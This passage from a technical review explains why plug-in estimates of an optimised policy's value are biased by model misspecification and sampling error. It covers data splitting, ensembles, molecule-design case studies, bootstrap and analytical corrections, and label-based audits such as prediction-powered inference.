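| English speaker, city B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Other, city A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other, city B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every score is exactly right on average. The optimiser sends everyone to city A, where the predicted employment rate is 0.55. The true rate is 0.50, the same as under the lottery, so the reported gain of 0.05 does not exist.

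Since B(pi) = E_P[w (f_inf - f*)], perfect calibration makes the bias zero if the density ratio w depends only on the score, because the misfit averages zero at every score. This condition would hold for a policy that draws outputs from P and keeps the high-scoring ones. It fails when the policy picks the best option separately for each person. In the example, the policy chooses an option scored 0.5 for refugees who do not speak English and rejects an option with the same score for those who do. An ordinary calibration curve misses the error because it pools all the assignments. The error would show if the analyst compared predictions with outcomes only among refugees whom the lottery had sent to city A.

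### Stability and random assignment

To check stability, analysts refit the predictor to resampled data and see how much the estimate changes. Small changes mean that chance variation in the sample has little influence on f^. In the triangular example, with 1,000 data points instead of unlimited data, the predicted value at t = 1 would vary across fresh samples with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. A 95% interval would run from roughly 9.85 to 10.05, even though the policy earns 0.

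Misspecification can even produce stability, because a rigid model class has less room to change when it is fitted to a new sample. In the refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues, the most stable of three model types showed its full bias again when they refitted it to resampled data.

Random assignment of past actions addresses unrecorded differences between people, which can make an action look better than it is. It does not change the model class, which can still be misspecified, as in the triangular example, where actions were randomly assigned. With random assignment, analysts also know the probability of each past action, so they can estimate a policy's value from recorded outcomes by inverse probability weighting. None of the 53 papers in the survey had data from a randomised trial.

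### A separate evaluation model

Some analysts split the data in two, fit a predictor to each half, optimise the policy against the first predictor and report the policy's score under the second. The second predictor's chance errors are then unrelated to the choice of policy, which removes the optimizer's curse. Complete separation takes four samples, because optimisation and final scoring each need one sample to fit a predictor and another to supply the cases.

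Splitting works well when the choice is among a few options for everyone and the estimate for each option is the plain average of its outcomes, as in a simple A/B test. Such averages have no misfit. With a misspecified class, however, both halves lead towards the same f_inf. If f^1 and f^2 are the two predictors, the difference between the scores they give to the policy is

J(pi, f^1) - J(pi, f^2) = [J(pi, f^1) - J(pi, f_inf)] - [J(pi, f^2) - J(pi, f_inf)].

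The true reward f* doesn't appear in this equation. Both bracketed terms are sampling errors, so the predictors can agree closely however large the misspecification bias is. In the triangular example with unlimited data, both halves give the same line and the same estimate of 9.95. With 500 examples in each half, the second estimate would still be 9.95, give or take about 0.08.

Data splitting probably has a good reputation because of its use in ordinary prediction, where the held-out half supplies true outcomes to compare with the predictions. Kajino and colleagues point out that in estimating a policy's value, the held-out half is instead used to train another predictor, whose own bias can be as large as the reuse bias it is supposed to measure.

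### A correct model class with a penalty

Flexible model classes are more likely to contain the true reward, but they need regularisation. Bastani and colleagues show that a penalty can produce a stable false gain even when the class is correct and the analyst splits the data.

The example has two locations, A and B, and describes each refugee by one number, x, which has a standard normal distribution. In the past, almost all refugees were assigned to B. The expected outcome is bx at both locations, with b positive, so every assignment policy has the same value. The predictor is linear in t, x and tx, where t is 1 for location B and 0 for location A. The correct coefficients are 0, b and 0, so the model is correctly specified.

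The analyst fits the coefficients by ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. At location B, x and tx are equal, so the data there determine only the sum of their coefficients, which must be close to b. The sum of squares is b^2 if the coefficient of x is b and that of tx is zero, but only b^2/2 if both are b/2. With few examples from A, the fitted coefficients are therefore both close to b/2. The predictions are then correct at B, but about bx/2 at A, half the true value.

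For a refugee with negative x, bx/2 is higher than bx, so A looks better than B. The optimiser sends everyone with negative x to A and everyone else to B. The predicted average outcome is b/(2 sqrt(2 pi)), or about 0.2b, where pi is the constant 3.14. The true average is 0. The predictor is still accurate on the historical data. If 1% of refugees went to A, the equal split adds only 0.0025b^2 to the mean squared error. A predictor fitted to a separate half of the data would make the same split and predict the same gain.

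This optimism belongs to the sampling part, not to the misspecification bias, because the analyst relaxes the penalty as data accumulate. With unlimited data from any fixed P, the fit would return the correct coefficients, so f_inf equals f*. If the analyst never relaxed the penalty, the same error would count as misspecification bias.

The next table gives the optimism, excluding chance variation, for several penalties and several shares of refugees at A. The penalty is the weight on the sum of squared coefficients when that sum is added to the mean squared error.

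| Penalty | 10% at A | 1% at A | 0.1% at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12b | 0.18b | 0.19b |
| 0.01 | 0.03b | 0.13b | 0.19b |
| 0.001 | 0.004b | 0.03b | 0.13b |

In each column, the optimism fades as the penalty falls, so in a fixed setting more data would eventually remove it. Along the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the share at A falls as fast as the penalty, and the optimism stays at 0.12b to 0.13b. In the theorem of Bastani and colleagues, the share falls even faster. It shrinks in proportion to 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of examples, while the penalty can shrink as slowly as n^(-1/4). The optimism then persists at every sample size, even though accuracy and stability approach perfection as n grows.

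The theorem guarantees optimism of at least 0.13b minus a remainder that vanishes as n grows, which is somewhat less than 0.2b. Its constants are loose, so at 95% confidence the guaranteed optimism is above zero only with roughly 14 million examples or more. The table shows that the effect occurs with fewer examples, provided an action is rare relative to the penalty. An analyst with a fixed data set can't rely on the bias eventually vanishing, and has to check how many examples there are of the actions that the policy favours.

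### Agreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of predictors that an analyst trains on the same task with different random seeds or different samples. Many researchers use the disagreement among its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce. For squared error, the limits of this measure follow from a standard identity. If f_1 to f_S are the members and f_bar is their average, then at any output

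average of (f_i - f*)^2 = average of (f_i - f_bar)^2 + (f_bar - f*)^2.

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the members, and the second is the error they share. As the data grow, every member approaches f_inf, so the first term goes to zero and the second approaches the squared misfit. In the four-action example with noise and 10,000 labels per sample, almost all lines fitted to independent samples would predict between 4.7 and 4.9 at x = 3, where the true reward is 3.

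Ensemble members with the same architecture can also share errors that come from regularisation. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble of small neural networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise at low x, and is smooth but noisy at high x. The networks missed the oscillations but disagreed little at low x. The ensemble's noise estimate included the error instead. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same confusion of error with noise in ensembles of classifiers that are too restricted, such as linear models on a highly nonlinear problem, but stresses that it disappears when the models are expressive enough.

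Neural networks do not always converge on one function, so their ensembles can remain informative with large data sets. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that ensembles capture the uncertainty due to randomness in training, which appears to be the largest component. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how disagreement changes with scale in language models. They took the members' average loss in excess of the minimum that any predictor could reach, and split it into a visible part that pooling the members removes and an invisible part that remains. In the DataDecide models trained on the C4 web corpus, their fitted exponents imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%, so the visible share of the error grows with model size. The exact share is uncertain because the minimum loss is unknown. These results are also averages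 over ordinary text, not over outputs that an optimiser has selected.

In the same study, adding data affected disagreement between ensemble members much less than increasing model size did. In a family of small character-level models, disagreement changed little after an early phase of training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that members disagree less when they share more of their training before branching. This matters for ensembles that developers make by fine-tuning one model several times, because their members share that model's errors.

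Training an ensemble's members independently improves its uncertainty estimates, but they may still be too narrow. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble that predicts a robot's motion and whose members share part of one network. Training the members independently made the uncertainty estimates about twice as good. At 100 steps ahead, the estimates were still 5.2 times too narrow, and intervals that should have contained the outcome 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time. Misspecification and the accumulation of errors over many steps are both possible reasons for the remaining gap.

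### Second predictors in molecule and sequence design

Drug designers have used second predictors as controls but have disagreed about what the results mean. The dispute began with *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz and co-authors, 2019). Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduce its experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*.

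Renz and co-authors randomly split each of three public data sets of molecules tested for activity against a protein into two halves with equal proportions of active molecules. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the first half and optimised molecules against its score. They also trained two control forests, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. With all three generators they tried, the optimised score kept rising while the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. They concluded that the generators exploited quirks of one particular forest or sample, and suggested stopping the optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

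Langevin and colleagues replied that the forests had disagreed before any optimisation took place. They set aside 10% of each data set, added chemically similar molecules and scored the enlarged set with all three forests. Among the molecules that the first forest rated highest, its scores differed from those of the forest trained on the other half of the data by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one protein, EGFR, even molecules that the first forest scored between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from the other. They used such comparisons to calculate the range of control scores expected at each stage if the generator merely found ordinary high-scoring molecules. The observed control scores did not fall below this range.

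They then built two cases in which the forests agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and put one of each pair in each half. For JAK2, they used more trees and required at least three molecules in each leaf instead of one. In both cases, the gap between optimised and control scores largely disappeared. But they had also changed the generators' starting molecules, so the better agreement between the forests may not be the only cause.

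Kajino and colleagues summarise this reply as blaming the data split, whose halves were far from identically distributed. The ALDH1 result fits that explanation, but the JAK2 result came from changing the forests. Langevin and colleagues themselves blame small, noisy data sets, which can yield many predictors that are equally accurate overall but disagree about the best molecules. The original sets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, of which 40 to 140 were active. Langevin and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out exploitation by the generators.

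Both sides were arguing about the sampling part of the error. All the forests came from one model class and used the same 1,024-bit description of each molecule, so any misfit from either would affect them all. A gap between their scores is a warning that the estimate depends on the sample or the seed. Closing the gap removes that warning but doesn't bring the scores closer to the true activity. Even in the two cases where the forests agreed, one generator produced molecules that chemists would reject, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. This doesn't prove that the predicted activity was wrong, since nobody made and tested these molecules. Iktos' *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (2023) describes how molecules with high predicted activity often turn out to be inactive when chemists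 make and test them, mostly because the true scores stagnate or fall as the generator pushes the predicted ones higher.

Agreement among evaluation models can also mislead researchers who are comparing design methods. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) ranked 12 methods for designing DNA and protein sequences with learned evaluation models like those the field uses in place of laboratory tests. On the protein task, retraining one evaluation model with five seeds put three different methods in first place. Changing its architecture had a larger effect. One method came last under two architectures and second under another. On the DNA task, all five seeds put the same method, BootGen, first. The paper attributes this lead to sequences far from the training data, where the evaluation models are unreliable, and does not take it as evidence that BootGen is the best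 method.

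## Measuring both parts where the true reward is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true reward and can compare predictors with it, whereas sample splits and ensembles only compare predictors with one another. The measured errors are specific to the simulated problem, but they can indicate whether a given model class, data source and optimiser tend to produce a large misspecification bias, and how much of the error a larger sample would remove.

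### The procedure

Kajino and colleagues designed their test for molecules, but the same steps work for any plug-in estimate.

1. Choose a function that can score every possible output, and treat it as f*. A convenient choice is a predictor that somebody has already fitted to a large real data set.
2. Draw N outputs from the data distribution P and label them with f*, adding noise if real labels would be noisy.
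3. Fit f^ to these examples and optimise the policy against it, exactly as in the real application.
4. Draw a much larger, independent sample from P, label it in the same way, and train a second predictor on it with the same training procedure. This predictor approximates f_inf.
5. Generate outputs from the policy and score them with f^, with the second predictor and with f*.

The three average scores are J(pi, f^), J(pi, f_inf) and J*(pi). The first minus the second is the sampling part, and the second minus the third is the misspecification bias. Scoring the same outputs with all three functions helps, because chance variation in the policy's outputs then largely cancels in the differences. The optimiser must not use the second predictor, since that would produce a different policy with a different bias. Steps 2 to 5 need repeating on several fresh samples, because the sampling part from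 a single sample can be positive or negative.

### Reading the plot against sample size

The researcher then repeats the test at several sample sizes and plots the three averages against N. The average gap between J(pi, f^) and J(pi, f_inf) should shrink toward zero as N grows, roughly in proportion to 1/N once N is moderately large. If several options are tied for best, the gap shrinks more slowly.

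If the predictor is misspecified, the gap between J(pi, f_inf) and J*(pi) should usually settle at a nonzero value as the sample grows. It may change before then, because each sample size leads to different policies. With more data, an optimiser may get better at finding outputs that f_inf overrates, which widens the gap.

A total error that stays flat as the sample grows can come from the winner's curse rather than misfit. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) simulates a system that picks, for each test item, the action with the highest measured gain. No action was truly better for any item, so the true value of choosing item by item was zero. The plug-in estimate was 0.125 with 80 items and 0.128 with 1,200, and its bootstrap interval excluded zero in every run. The winner's curse persisted because each new item came with its own noisy measurements, so adding items did not reduce the noise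 behind each choice. In the paper's real data, choosing on one set of measurements and scoring on another reduced the estimate from 0.101 to 0.056. The plot's horizontal axis must therefore count something that reduces the noise in the scores the optimiser compares.

### The molecule experiment

Kajino and colleagues applied the test to molecules that inhibit CCR5, a receptor on immune cells. The reward is pIC50, a logarithmic measure of potency. A molecule with a pIC50 one unit higher has the same effect at a tenth of the concentration. For the true reward, they used a predictor from *Learning To Navigate The Synthetically Accessible Chemical Space Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that had been trained on ChEMBL, a database of compounds and their measured activity.

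The policy makes a molecule by simulated chemistry. Given a starting molecule, it chooses one of 64 reaction templates. For the 49 templates that need two reactants, it also chooses a partner from 150,560 commercially available substances. Kajino and colleagues allowed only one reaction per molecule, to reduce the variance of the estimates.

| Element of the test | Choice in the experiment |
|---|---|
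| True reward f* | CCR5 predictor trained on ChEMBL data |
| Data distribution P | Molecules made by a random policy |
| Sample size N | 64 to 8,192, doubling each time, with five repeats |
| Predictor f^ | Network with one hidden layer of 96 units, reading 1,024 bits |
| Approximation to f_inf | Predictor trained on 100,000 separate examples |
| Optimiser | Actor-critic reinforcement learning |
| Each average score | 1,000 trajectories (runs of the policy) |

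At N = 128, the misspecification bias was roughly twice the sampling part. About two thirds of the error in these policies' estimated values would therefore have remained with unlimited data. From N = 128 upwards, the sampling part shrank as the sample grew. Smaller samples did not follow this pattern, and Kajino and colleagues suggest that they were too small for the approximation behind the 1/N rate to hold.

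The policies' true value was about 6.8 and changed little with N, while a random policy scored 5.8. Optimisation therefore raised the true value by about one unit, which is a tenfold increase in potency according to the stand-in reward. Policies from different samples also resembled one another. Kajino and colleagues conclude that the sampling part came mainly from training the predictor on few examples rather than from using the same examples twice.

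They plot the biases as curves without listing their values, but the scales of the plots show roughly how large they are. The plot against sample size runs from 6.75 to about 8.5, so with a true value near 6.8 the total error was at most about 1.7. A second plot shows the two biases separately for N = 1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1.0. Neither was much larger than the real gain, but errors of this size could still seriously distort a reported improvement.

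### Weak points of the design

The true value of 6.8 is itself a prediction, since nobody made these molecules and tested them on the receptor. A network may fit another model's predictions more easily than real potencies, which can change sharply after a small change in structure. Fitted models tend to smooth out such jumps. If the stand-in and the predictor use the same 1,024 bits as input, two molecules with identical bits also have identical rewards, which rules out one source of misfit. The experiment may therefore understate the bias that the same network would have on laboratory data.

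It could also overstate the bias, because the stand-in has to extrapolate when it scores molecules unlike those in ChEMBL, and it may vary there in ways that the real receptor does not. A checker can repeat the test with several stand-ins that differ in model class and inputs. A large bias under all of them would be a serious warning, but a consistently small one would be weaker reassurance, because fitted models may be similarly smooth.

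The labels in the experiment were exact, unlike laboratory measurements. Noise would have increased the variability of f^ without changing f_inf, so the two-to-one ratio at N = 128 does not apply to noisy data. Allowing several reactions in a row might also have changed the ratio, by letting the policy move further from the data.

The second predictor only approximates f_inf, and the measured misspecification bias includes its sampling part. If this part shrinks in proportion to 1/N, then at 100,000 examples it is about 8% of the sampling part at N = 8,192 and 0.1% of the sampling part at N = 128. This is small enough to ignore over most of the plot.

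This calculation assumes that 100,000 examples are enough for the 1/N rate to hold on the molecules the policy makes. For one starting molecule, 49 templates and 150,560 partners give up to 7.4 million combinations, although many do not react. A random sample of 100,000 molecules may contain few that resemble the ones the policy makes most often. The second predictor's predictions for those molecules could still be changing after its average error over P has settled.

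The measured bias may also depend on training time. Kajino and colleagues trained their predictors for 10,000 steps with 128 examples per step, so a network with 128 training examples sees each one 10,000 times, while a network with 100,000 sees each one only about 13 times. If the second network stopped before it had converged, longer training might remove some of the measured bias. That part still counts as misspecification bias, because f_inf is defined as the result of the whole training procedure, but reducing it takes more training rather than a richer model class. To check the approximation of f_inf, one can train the second network on 50,000 and 200,000 examples, double the number of steps and change the random seed. If J(pi, f_inf) hardly changes, the approximation is probably good enough.

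### Why a train-test split misjudges the sampling part

In a real application, the analyst knows neither f* nor f_inf but can still estimate the sampling part. This part depends on how the predictor and policy vary from sample to sample, which the analyst can imitate with the available data.

Kajino and colleagues treat the reported value as a function of two samples, one that trains the policy and one that trains the predictor used for scoring. They expand this function around P. First-order effects average to zero, because random samples deviate from P by nothing on average. The second-order effects leave

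average sampling part = (A + C/2)/N + terms of order 1/N^2.

A is the effect of reuse, which arises when the same example influences both the policy and the predictor that scores it. C is the effect of curvature. A predictor usually responds nonlinearly to its training sample, so f^ differs slightly from f_inf on average.

Now suppose that the analyst trains a policy and a predictor on a share s of the examples, trains a second predictor on the rest, and takes the difference between the two predictors' scores as an estimate of the sampling part. The expansion shows that, up to terms of order 1/N^2, this difference averages

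[A/s + (C/2)(1/s - 1/(1 - s))]/N.

With two equal halves, this is 2A/N. The split doubles the reuse effect and misses the curvature effect, because both predictors have the same curvature error. The split's error is therefore of order 1/N, the same order as the sampling part itself. In the molecule experiment the policies hardly depended on the sample, so A was probably small, and an even split would have found almost no sampling part.

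In ordinary prediction, C is zero because the test examples are used only to compute an average, which is linear in the sample. The remaining error comes from training on fewer examples, which inflates the reuse effect by a factor of 1/s, or about 1.1 if 90% of the data are used for training.

The four-action example shows how wrong a split can be. The policy always chooses x = 3, so A is zero. A shortage of examples at x = 3 raises the fitted line there by more than a similar surplus lowers it. The line's average height at x = 3 is therefore about 4.8 + 3/N, so C/2 is 3. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kajino and colleagues give linear models as a case where f^ equals f_inf on average. This is true if the class contains f*, but here the misfit adds the 3/N.

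| Quantity at N = 1,000 | Average, to leading order |
|---|---|
| True sampling part | 0.003 |
| Estimate from two equal halves | 0 |
| Estimate from a split with 80% for training | -0.011 |
| Bootstrap estimate | 0.003 |
| Misspecification bias | 1.8 |

The uneven split even gives the wrong sign, because the second predictor has only 200 examples and a larger curvature error than the first. In this example, the sampling part is on average too small to matter.

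Using separate data for only some of the steps can increase the bias. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies a doubly robust estimate, which corrects the plug-in value with the predictor's errors on recorded outcomes. The optimistic bias grew when the policy came from the full sample and only the predictor came from held-out data. The optimiser had selected cases whose recorded outcomes were high by chance. A predictor fitted to the same outcomes also fits much of this chance variation, so its errors are small, whereas a held-out predictor leaves large positive errors that the estimate adds to the policy's value.

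### The bootstrap

The bootstrap repeats the whole procedure on imitation samples drawn from the real one:

1. Fit f^ to the N real examples, optimise pi against it and compute J(pi, f^).
2. Draw N examples at random from the real sample, with replacement. Some examples appear several times and others not at all.
3. Train a new predictor f_m on this resample, and optimise a new policy pi_m against it.
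4. Score pi_m with f_m and with f^, and record the difference J(pi_m, f_m) - J(pi_m, f^).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 M times, average the differences, and subtract the average from J(pi, f^).

In the imitation, the real sample replaces P and f^ replaces f_inf. The analyst can compute the difference in step 4 exactly because f^ is known. Kajino and colleagues prove that, averaged over samples, the bootstrap estimates the sampling part with an error of order 1/N^2. For a single sample, the bootstrap estimate typically differs from the average sampling part by an amount of order 1/N^1.5, not counting the error from using a limited number of resamples.

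The correction applies only to the average of the sampling part, so a confidence interval must still account for variation between samples.

Kajino and colleagues chose M = 20 after a preliminary experiment, which meant training 20 extra policies and 20 extra predictors. These runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. At N = 1,000 the bootstrap underestimated the sampling part, but subtracting its estimate still brought the plug-in estimate closer to J(pi, f_inf).

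The proof assumes that the trained policy and predictor respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Choosing between tied options violates this assumption. Suppose two options have the same true value, and the analyst estimates each by the average of N outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.56/sqrt(N) on average. But one option looks better by chance in the real sample, and the bootstrap simulates new data as if this difference were genuine. This makes the simulated choice easier, so the bootstrap recovers only about 71% of the bias on average, however large N is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares corrections for randomised experiments and finds that the best one depends on the analyst's objective and the likely size of the true effects.

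### Analytical corrections

The bootstrap treats the optimiser as a black box. Other methods use mathematical knowledge of the optimisation problem to correct the in-sample estimate, often with less computation or less data. Bastani and colleagues note that these methods generally use data more efficiently than splitting, but researchers must tailor them to each optimisation method. Approximating A and C numerically has no such advantage. Kajino and colleagues calculate that it would require 3M policies and 3M predictors and perform about as well as the bootstrap.

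*Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization* (Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki, 2018) proposes a parameter perturbation method, which adds estimation error and measures how the reported optimum responds. Suppose the error in the model's parameters were g times its actual size, and let R(g) be the average reported optimum. A small increase in g raises the reported optimum by changing the scores and by changing the choice. The change in choice has no first-order effect because the choice was already optimal for the old scores. If the objective is linear in the parameters, the effect of changing the scores at g = 1 equals the amount by which the errors inflate the chosen option's score. The slope of R at g = 1 is therefore the average optimistic bias.

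To estimate this slope, the analyst refits the model to random subsets of N/(1 + h)^2 examples, which makes the error about 1 + h times as large. With h = 0.1, each subset has 83% of the data. The analyst optimises again with each refitted model, divides the average rise in the reported optimum by h, and subtracts the result from the original estimate. With tied options, R is a straight line in g, so the method removes the whole bias on average, unlike the bootstrap. A small h makes the result noisy, while a large one generally leaves more bias.

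Ito and colleagues tried the method on the prices of 50 beers in a Tokyo supermarket. Their regression models predicted that optimised prices would raise gross profit from 106,348 to 490,502 yen, an increase of 361%. The corrected prediction was 124,477 yen, an increase of 17%. This is much more plausible, but nobody tried the new prices. The method also assumes that the estimated parameters are correct on average, which requires demand to follow the form of the regression. If customers respond differently to deep discounts than the regression allows, the 17% estimate still includes the resulting error.

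*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) addresses problems with many uncertain quantities and few measurements of each. Its correction estimates how the optimum changes with the variance of the noise. In one example, 14 options are worth 1 and 86 are worth -1. The analyst measures each option three times, with a noise variance of 2, and accepts every option whose average measurement is positive.

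| Estimate of the policy's total value | Average over simulations |
|---|---|
| In-sample | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | -1.86 |
| Gupta and colleagues' correction | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

Cross-validation misestimates the policy's value because it sets aside one of the three measurements. It accurately estimates the value of a policy based on two measurements (-1.87), but the analyst will use the policy based on all three. The correction avoids this problem by using all the data for the policy. But it assumes that predictions are noisy and unbiased, so it would not detect a predictor that systematically overrates some options.

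The same limit applies to the bootstrap. The misfit cancels in the difference between two scores, as it does with predictors fitted to separate halves of the data. A successful correction therefore moves the estimate from J(pi, f^) to J(pi, f_inf). If the sampling part is negative and the misspecification bias is positive, this moves the estimate further from the true value.

Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022) therefore treat the two problems separately in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*. They point out that non-random past choices and misspecification generally bias plug-in predictions. They first adjust the predictor for the probabilities of past choices, then use an extension of the perturbation method to remove the bias that optimisation introduces.

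A pair of in-sample corrections can measure misspecification directly when the analyst can compute the cost of any decision for every recorded event. A shop must order stock before it knows the demand, for example, but a record of one day's demand is enough to calculate what any order would have earned that day. Averaging over the recorded days gives an estimate that needs no reward model, and its only bias comes from reusing the same records to fit and evaluate the decision. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a correction for this bias in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. For each record, they multiply how far the record shifts the fitted parameters by how much that shift changes the cost of the decision on the same record. The average product, divided by the number of records, gives the size of the correction. The analyst solves the optimisation problem only once, whereas leave-one-out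 cross-validation solves it again for every record.

Iyengar and colleagues also correct the model-based estimate, which averages the cost over demand drawn from a fitted distribution. If the chosen family of distributions does not contain the true one, this second estimate approaches the value under the best-fitting member of the family, the counterpart of J(pi, f_inf), while the first estimate approaches the true value. The difference between the two corrected estimates therefore measures the effect of misspecification on the decision. The shop can use it to judge whether an exponential model of demand, for example, is good enough.

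This comparison requires a record of the outcome of every possible decision. Such a record is not available in problems like refugee placement and molecular design, so the analyst must either reweight the outcomes of past choices or measure new outcomes.

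## Estimating the bias from true rewards

An analyst can measure how wrong a plug-in estimate is, without a simulated reward, by comparing it with true rewards for the policy's own choices. These rewards can come from new outcomes measured for some of the policy's outputs, or from past cases in which somebody made the choice that the policy would make.

### Labelling new outputs of the policy

To audit a policy, the analyst draws n of its outputs x at random, measures each outcome y, and averages the differences f^(x) - y. Label noise averages out, so the average estimates J(pi, f^) - J*(pi), the total error of the plug-in estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by sqrt(n).

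In the four-action example, let f^ be the best-fitting line. Every output is x = 3, every prediction is 4.8, and the labels have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The average difference between prediction and label is about 1.8, and a 95% interval extends 1.96/sqrt(n) on either side. A margin of 0.2 requires about 96 labels, and a margin of 0.1 about 384. Detecting the bias requires far fewer, since nine labels give a margin of 0.65, which is enough to distinguish an error of 1.8 from zero.

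The audited outputs must be a random sample of what the policy would produce in use. If chemists can make only some of the proposed molecules, the audit covers only those. The labels must also be actual outcomes, not another model's predictions.

This kind of audit does not separate the bias due to misspecification from the bias due to sampling. To separate them, the analyst keeps the policy and its labelled outputs fixed and, as in the simulation test, scores those outputs with evaluators trained by the original procedure on larger and larger independent samples from P. The gap between the average score and the average label then approaches the misspecification bias, which is 1.8 in the example. If the gap shrank towards zero instead, more data would solve the problem.

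Fresh data may run out before the scores level off. If the average score differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/N, the analyst can estimate the limit by doubling the score from an evaluator trained on N examples and subtracting the score from one trained on N/2. The 1/N terms cancel on average, but the result is noisier than either score.

The audited outputs should stay out of the evaluators' training data, because adding them changes P and therefore f_inf. Suppose the analyst adds 100 labelled outputs at x = 3 to 100 examples in the original proportions. The best-fitting line becomes 0.9 + 0.8x, which predicts 3.3 at x = 3. This line scores the policy much better, but an analyst who compared its prediction with the labels would wrongly conclude that the original estimate was off by 0.3.

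### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labels are often expensive, while the predictor can score any number of outputs at almost no cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Given n labelled outputs and m unlabelled ones from the same policy, their estimate of the true value is

(average of f^ over the m unlabelled outputs) - (average of f^ - y over the n labelled outputs).

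The part after the minus sign, which they call the rectifier, is the audit's estimate of the total error. The result is unbiased for any predictor, however misspecified, if the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution and nobody used the labels to train the predictor. Its variance is

Var(f^ - y)/n + Var(f^)/m,

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. With labels alone the variance would be Var(y)/n. When m is large, the predictions therefore help if the predictor's errors vary less than the labels do. A constant error does no harm, since the correction removes it. A predictor that overrated every output by exactly 1.8 would be as useful as a perfect one.

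Predictions don't help with the policy that always chooses x = 3, because they never vary. For other policies, they can make the estimate worse. For example, if a policy chooses x = 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, its labels have a variance of 1.24, but the line's errors on them have a variance of 2.42. The combined method would therefore need almost twice as many labels as a plain average for the same precision. The line explains 70% of the variation in true rewards over the data distribution, but its scores are uncorrelated with true rewards over this policy's outputs. Optimisation may often weaken the correlation in this way, because it keeps mainly high-scoring outputs, and the remaining differences in their scores can be due more to misfit than to differences in true reward.

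Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, lambda:

(average label) + lambda × (average f^ on unlabelled outputs - average f^ on labelled outputs).

Setting lambda to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The variance is lowest when lambda is Cov(y, f^)/[(1 + n/m) Var(f^)]. If r is the correlation between predictions and labels, the variance is then Var(y)/n multiplied by [1 - r^2/(1 + n/m)]. With a correlation of 0.8 and far more unlabelled outputs than labels, this factor is 0.36, so about 35 labels give the same variance as 96 labels without predictions. For the mixed policy above, the best lambda is 0.

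With large samples, the tuned method is never worse than labels alone. But analysts want predictions mainly when labels are scarce, and they must then estimate lambda from those few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when the tuned method still improves on labels alone. For normally distributed data and unlimited predictions, the correlation must exceed 1/sqrt(n - 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 96. Using the same labels to choose lambda and estimate the mean also tends to make the intervals too narrow. An analyst can avoid this by choosing lambda on one half of the labels, estimating the mean on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. The required correlation then rises to 1/sqrt(n/2 - 2), or 0.35 for 20 labels.

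The gain can be large when the predictor is good. In simulations in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the average 95% interval at the smallest sample size was 1.15 wide with labels alone and 0.56 wide with a fitted predictor. Matching the narrower width with labels alone would take about four times as many labels. At the largest sample size, the widths were 0.51 and 0.38. The intervals contained the true value in 94 to 95% of runs.

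An analyst without an independent predictor can use cross-prediction, a version that gets both the predictor and the correction from one small labelled set (Zrnic and Candès, 2023, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*). It gives more precise results than reserving some labels for training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reviews versions for labels that are missing non-randomly, as when some molecules are harder to make. These versions generally assume that recorded features explain which outputs lack a label. The original method also covers quantiles, which suit fields where the best outputs matter more than the average. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends it to measures such as false positive rates.

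### Labels from an earlier policy

An audit applies only to the policy that produced the labelled outputs. Suppose the analyst audits the mixed policy and correctly finds an average error of zero. The developers then optimise further, until the policy always chooses x = 3. If the analyst keeps the old correction, the new estimate is 4.8 and the whole bias of 1.8 remains. The old audit's confidence interval does not reflect this bias, however narrow it is.

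Some of the old labels can still be used to estimate the new policy's value. About 29 of the 96 labelled outputs from the mixed policy have x = 3, and their average outcome is an estimate of that value. The other labels contribute nothing without a reward model. Using one set of labels to choose among several retrained policies also brings back the winner's curse, so the final policy's value needs to be estimated from labels that weren't used to choose it.

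### Reweighting logged outcomes

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) applies the same idea to outcomes recorded under past practice. Each of n logged outcomes gets a weight equal to the density ratio, w(x) = pi(x)/P(x):

J_IPW = (1/n) × sum of w(x_i) y_i.

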